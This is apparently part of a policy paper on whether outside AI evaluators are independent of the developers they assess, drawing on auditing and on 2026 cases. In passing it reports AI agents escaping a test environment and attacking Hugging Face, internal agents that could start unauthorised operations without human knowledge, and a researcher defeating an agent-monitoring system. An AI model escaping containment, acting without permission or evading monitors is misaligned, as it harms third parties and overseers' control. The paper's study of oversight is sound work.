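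A strict ban could also make evaluations worse. Suppose a lab's safeguards have ten serious weaknesses. A former insider might find nine and report seven, while an outsider new to the field might find five and report them all. The insider's report exposes more weaknesses despite her bias. But counting weaknesses overstates the value of her report if the two she leaves out are the most embarrassing to her friends, since those may also be the most dangerous.

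Narrow tests are also easier for a state agency to apply, for the same reasons as in auditing. Kalkar and colleagues report that many of the American bills acknowledge the lack of settled standards and refer to existing guidance. Legislators may therefore have chosen a general word such as "independence" deliberately, so that an agency can write detailed criteria later without new legislation.

The shortage of qualified people is a strong argument against banning evaluators' ties but a weak one against asking about them. A law or standard can require evaluators to declare former jobs, close friendships and how they got the assignment, and exclude them only in the most serious cases. Charnock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, emphasizing "proportionate disclosure and management". As in auditing, these declarations are most useful to someone who can replace the evaluator or add a second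 one.

### The objection that narrow tests certify too much

Critics can object that the label "independent" is broader than the test behind it. A state that designates Alder as an independent verification organisation has checked its methods and finances, but the public will probably take "independent" to mean that Alder has no reason to favour the lab. In a Quinnipiac poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. Few of those respondents were likely to have been thinking about whether evaluators own shares in the labs.

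The label can also have legal effects. In Connecticut, if an approved IVO has verified a company's system, the company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A person harmed by that system might face a favourable finding about it from a friend of the team that built it. A court could give the finding little weight if it knew about the friendship, but the injured person would have to discover the friendship first, as the shareholders in Oracle did.

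The federal discussion draft would increase this danger by giving IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Unnoticed bias, the most likely effect of a friendship, is not wilful and so would carry no legal risk. In the earlier example of an audit firm, a false report became more profitable than an honest one once the chance of dismissal exceeded about 40 per cent. If immunity cut the expected penalty for a false report from $0.3 million to $0.1 million, that threshold would fall to about 13 per cent. By analogy, an AI evaluator with immunity would give in to milder pressure from a developer.

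Evaluators need some protection, because a developer could otherwise threaten to sue over an unwelcome report, but they need much less than general immunity. Charnock and colleagues propose a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Other people could still sue a careless evaluator. Brundage and colleagues likewise want safe harbours that avoid a "liability gap" and apply only to auditors who follow established best practices.

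Defenders of narrow tests of independence can argue that every licence certifies less than people assume, and that a modest check is better than the present lack of one. This is convincing for a registry such as California's, which does little harm if it lists a few evaluators who have friends at a lab, but much less so where the label helps a company in court or satisfies a legal duty to have an audit.

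More precise labels would partly answer the objection. Kalkar and colleagues propose that every evaluation produce a public statement of its scope and limits. That statement could also include the facts that two of Alder's six staff had worked for the head of safety and that she had chosen Alder. The designating agency would need these facts before the work began.

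## How independent AI evaluators are in practice

Alder is invented, but real developers choose their evaluators in much the same way. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of AI risk since March 2023, and a company took part in 19 of them. The other three covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's consent. METR takes no payment for these assessments, so it depends on developers mainly for invitations to do them, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have also given it access to their models and free use of them.

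### METR's pilot with four developers

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine whether the AI agents they used internally could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms. Each company provided its most capable internal model, the model's unedited reasoning, and non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report.

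None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. The report's main conclusion was unfavourable to the companies. It found that agents inside them could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them very robust.

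The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. A company could also leave the pilot silently any time before it approved non-public information for the report.

If developers can withdraw from a review without the public being told, the published report can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. Suppose five developers join a review, two have serious weaknesses, and one of those two withdraws after reading its private report. The public report then covers four developers, and the share with serious weaknesses falls from 40 to 25 per cent. This may well not have happened in METR's pilot, but readers could not tell if it had.

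METR also describes how its need for good relationships with companies affected its work. Partly for this reason, it offered the silent exit and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful author would cut such a claim anyway, so the omission would show bias only if METR would have kept an equally weak and irrelevant claim that made a company look good. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have.

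Brundage and colleagues only inferred from evaluators' incentives that they soften their findings. METR's account is better evidence because METR is describing pressure on its own decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and it may be right to. But Cook warns that accountants often do not notice what influences their judgment. The same applies to evaluators, so METR's list of affected decisions may be incomplete.

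In a separate project in March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. An Anthropic employee initiated the collaboration, according to METR. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Wiblin (2026) adds in *Landmark new METR report* that the researcher found the models surprisingly bad at key steps of exploiting such vulnerabilities.

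An invitation from inside the company evidently did not prevent unwelcome findings. The comparison with auditing may be weaker here. A finance chief rarely gains when an auditor finds an error, but a developer's safety staff may want an outsider to confirm that their team needs more money or authority. They have less reason to welcome criticism of safeguards they designed themselves. A friendship with the head of safety could therefore make an evaluator stricter with the company and more lenient with the safety team.

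### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, for an outside analysis, which came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms of the investigation. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third was a Redwood employee on contract to METR.

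OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them more complete records only on the last visit. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation covered only seven questions. It excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

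The investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them extremely long, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The model they mainly used, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had also run roughly 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they warned that its summaries might be too charitable. The investigators could not question the model that ran the other 95 per cent, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

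The written standards for AI evaluators focus on people and money, but an evaluator that relies on the developer's model for its analysis also depends on that developer for its judgment. An auditor would be in a similar position if she had to rely on the client's software to decide which invoices looked suspicious. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by repeating part of the analysis with another company's model, if the confidentiality terms allowed it.

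OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning in the public report, although their private report had over 100. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That statement doesn't cover changes of emphasis, which can affect what readers remember as much as missing information can.

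METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* treats such credits as weaker support for independence than a philanthropic grant, because the provider can withdraw them. The paper applies its framework to twelve African evaluation projects and finds that evaluators who designed their own tests but lacked control over the computing, data and model access were at most partly independent. It rates how much freedom evaluators had but does not measure whether dependent evaluators reported fewer problems.

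Wijk and colleagues also say they were aware that their report might discourage developers from admitting outsiders after future incidents. This affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Their motive is public-spirited, unlike an audit partner's fear of losing a fee, but it can soften a report in the same way. Replacing the investigators would not help, because anyone who wanted more outside investigations would have the same concern. A legal duty on developers to admit investigators after serious incidents would largely remove that concern.

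Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* disagreed on the forum LessWrong about whether the investigation was independent. One commenter praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call it independent, since OpenAI could redact the report and controlled future invitations. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return when their first access proved inadequate. Both points are fair, because the investigators got better evidence by asking for it but had no way of getting it if OpenAI had refused.

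### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by promising evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also endorsed editorial independence. But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October the companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

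AI developers have reason to worry about leaks to rivals, but a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. A description of how a developer trained a model might help a competitor copy it and also explain why the model deceives people. If the developer alone decides what counts as a secret, it can remove that explanation without having to dispute the finding that the model deceives people.

Reuters reports that the parties also discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer could protect secrets but might also make staff less willing to speak. Exclusivity could make an evaluator more dependent on the developer. DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients depends less on any one of them. A small evaluator that may work for only one developer at a time would have no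 other client if it lost that one. Applying the restriction only to individual staff would protect secrets with less harm to independence.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would fund their own work.

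The arrangement with Accenture appears to fall short in form as well as in substance. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, embedded evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties with the developer. An audit firm with a comparable joint business would probably breach SEC Rule 2-01. Accenture is large and has many other clients, though, so it could survive a quarrel with Anthropic more easily than a non-profit with 20 staff could. But the people who run the joint business may have more to lose from such a quarrel than the firm as a whole does.

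### OpenAI's four assessors

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November give a more detailed picture of what access means in practice.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
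| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers should therefore be able to judge how much a restriction weakened the conclusions, which they could not always do with METR's earlier pilot.

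The rules on staff interviews are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be told before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo cannot find it in the records, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

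These terms fall short of what most people would call employee-like access. The founder of another safety research group, quoted by Head Topics, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi objects, more basically, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

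Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much about what outsiders can examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so readers may want to discount its tone, but the published terms support its main complaint. The assessments could still be useful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, far more than most earlier evaluators received.

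Goodfire is closer to a consultant than an auditor, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work and will use the findings to improve the models. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, but the possibility of a future sale would give an evaluator's owners a stronger financial reason to stay on good terms with the developer than most fees could.

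OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which at least give the parties a place to declare personal ties. But OpenAI has less reason than the public to object to an evaluator who is too friendly, so someone else should see the declarations too.

### Shared careers and shared projects

People move between evaluators and developers in both directions. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. In July 2025, staff of METR, Apollo and UK AISI published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on reading models' reasoning for signs of trouble, together with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its two lead authors, Tomek Korbak of UK AISI and Mikita Balesni of Apollo, later joined OpenAI.

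Apollo Research also describes several earlier research projects with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to prevent deception. Many research funders would not let a scientist review a proposal by a recent co-author. By that standard, some of the best-qualified AI evaluators have a professional tie to the developers they assess, even if they own no shares and take no fees. The social entanglement that Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva described for the Center for Democracy & Technology in 2026 suggests that such ties are common but does not show that one changed a finding.

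Ties can also help outside scrutiny, as the case of Balesni and Korbak at OpenAI shows. OpenAI dismissed them and a third employee in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that both men believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni, as quoted by thezvi, later wrote that in his last week he had watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

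Outsiders cannot determine which account of the dismissals is right. If Balesni's account is right, these former evaluators wanted stricter outside review than their employer did, and their contacts gave evaluators an advantage that strangers would not have had. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees may now be more careful about talking to outsiders. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. An evaluator who relies on candid conversations would then learn less, even if her own judgment was independent.

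### A funder disclosed late

The best-known dispute over disclosure in AI evaluation concerned OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. The research institute Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, far more than any earlier model. Epoch disclosed the funding only around that time. OpenAI also had access to much of the collection, including solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role.

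Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on LessWrong in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more transparent. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that it supported Epoch's decision to keep a separate set of problems OpenAI had not seen.

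OpenAI, the company with the strongest interest in the result, had a say in when others could learn of its role. Its funding was disclosed in December, too late for the mathematicians to consider it when they decided whether to contribute. Nothing shows that the money distorted o3's score. In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The model version and test conditions differed, so the gap does not prove that the first score was wrong, but Epoch was evidently willing to publish a much lower score for its funder's model.

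### For and against working inside the developer

Charnock and colleagues favour close access because some dangers can't be seen from outside. An evaluator who can only query a model cannot tell whether the developer's staff read the alerts from their monitoring system. When evaluators work on site, the developer can also show them sensitive material without sending it elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and require the developer to explain any refusal. They would manage evaluators' ties to developers rather than ban all such ties, which they consider impractical.

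Kalkar and colleagues worry that developers largely control what evaluators examine, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. They expect this control to seem more normal as people come to think of an independent evaluator as someone who works inside a developer by invitation. They also think this idea of an evaluator narrows the purpose of evaluation. The same model may need outside review when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails, and an evaluator inside the developer's offices will not see how an employer uses it.

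The two groups disagree partly because they are concerned with different risks. Monitoring a developer's internal agents requires access to the developer, whereas detecting discrimination in hiring requires access to the employer. They disagree more deeply about whether voluntary embedding will lead to stronger oversight or substitute for it. Events in 2026 partly support each side. Apollo's right to explain its limitations in November was a clear improvement on the silent exit METR had offered in the spring, but OpenAI's terms were much weaker than Altman had promised two months earlier.

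An evaluator can work inside a company without being chosen by it. Charnock and colleagues cite precedents including nuclear power, banking and meat production, where government inspectors work on site and the company cannot replace them with others it prefers. The best arrangement would probably give AI evaluators the access these inspectors have and let someone outside the company select and pay them, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. Until a law or a pooled fund makes that possible, evaluators are right to accept developers' invitations if they can publish the terms, because refusing would leave the public with only the developers' own accounts.

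### Limiting the effect of ties

Rotation, one of the safeguards Charnock and colleagues suggest, can break up friendships that form during long assessments. It does less to reduce dependence, because the next evaluator will also want to be invited back. The old audit scheme in Gujarat required firms to rotate, and many still filed false reports. Rotation would also be difficult among OpenAI's four assessors, since each has a different task and speciality. Rotating people within Apollo's team would be easier, but they would all still have the same employer.

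Review by a colleague who has not worked on site has a similar limit, because even a reviewer with no friends at the developer belongs to an organisation that needs access to the next model. If confidentiality rules also allow her to read only the draft report, she can check whether the argument is clear but not whether the evaluators left something out. Agreements should therefore give at least one such reviewer access to the full records from the beginning.

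A second organisation could check the findings more independently by answering the same question without seeing the first one's conclusions. OpenAI's four assessments barely overlap, so if one assessor is too lenient, another's findings are unlikely to contradict it. Duplicating all four would be expensive in such a small field, but a developer or fund could duplicate the few judgments that matter most in deciding whether to release a model. Hiding the developer's name from the second reviewer would also help, where the developer cannot be identified from the records.

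No published study appears to have measured whether social or professional ties change the findings of AI evaluators. METR's statements are evidence that dependence on developers creates pressure, and the staff moves show that ties exist, but neither shows what an unconnected evaluator would have reported. A comparison of past evaluations would have the same problem as the auditing studies, because developers do not choose evaluators at random, and it would cover very few cases.

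An experiment could test whether personal ties to a developer make reviewers more lenient in judgments such as METR's decision about which of GPT-5.4's successes to count. Researchers could give the same records to many qualified reviewers, including some with friends or former colleagues at the developer, and tell a random half of them which company built the model. If knowing the company made connected reviewers more lenient but not unconnected ones, the tie would be a likely cause. The experiment would not measure how evaluators are affected by wanting the developer to invite them back. Unlike most safeguards under discussion, though, it could start without a developer's permission if it used a model that anyone can download.
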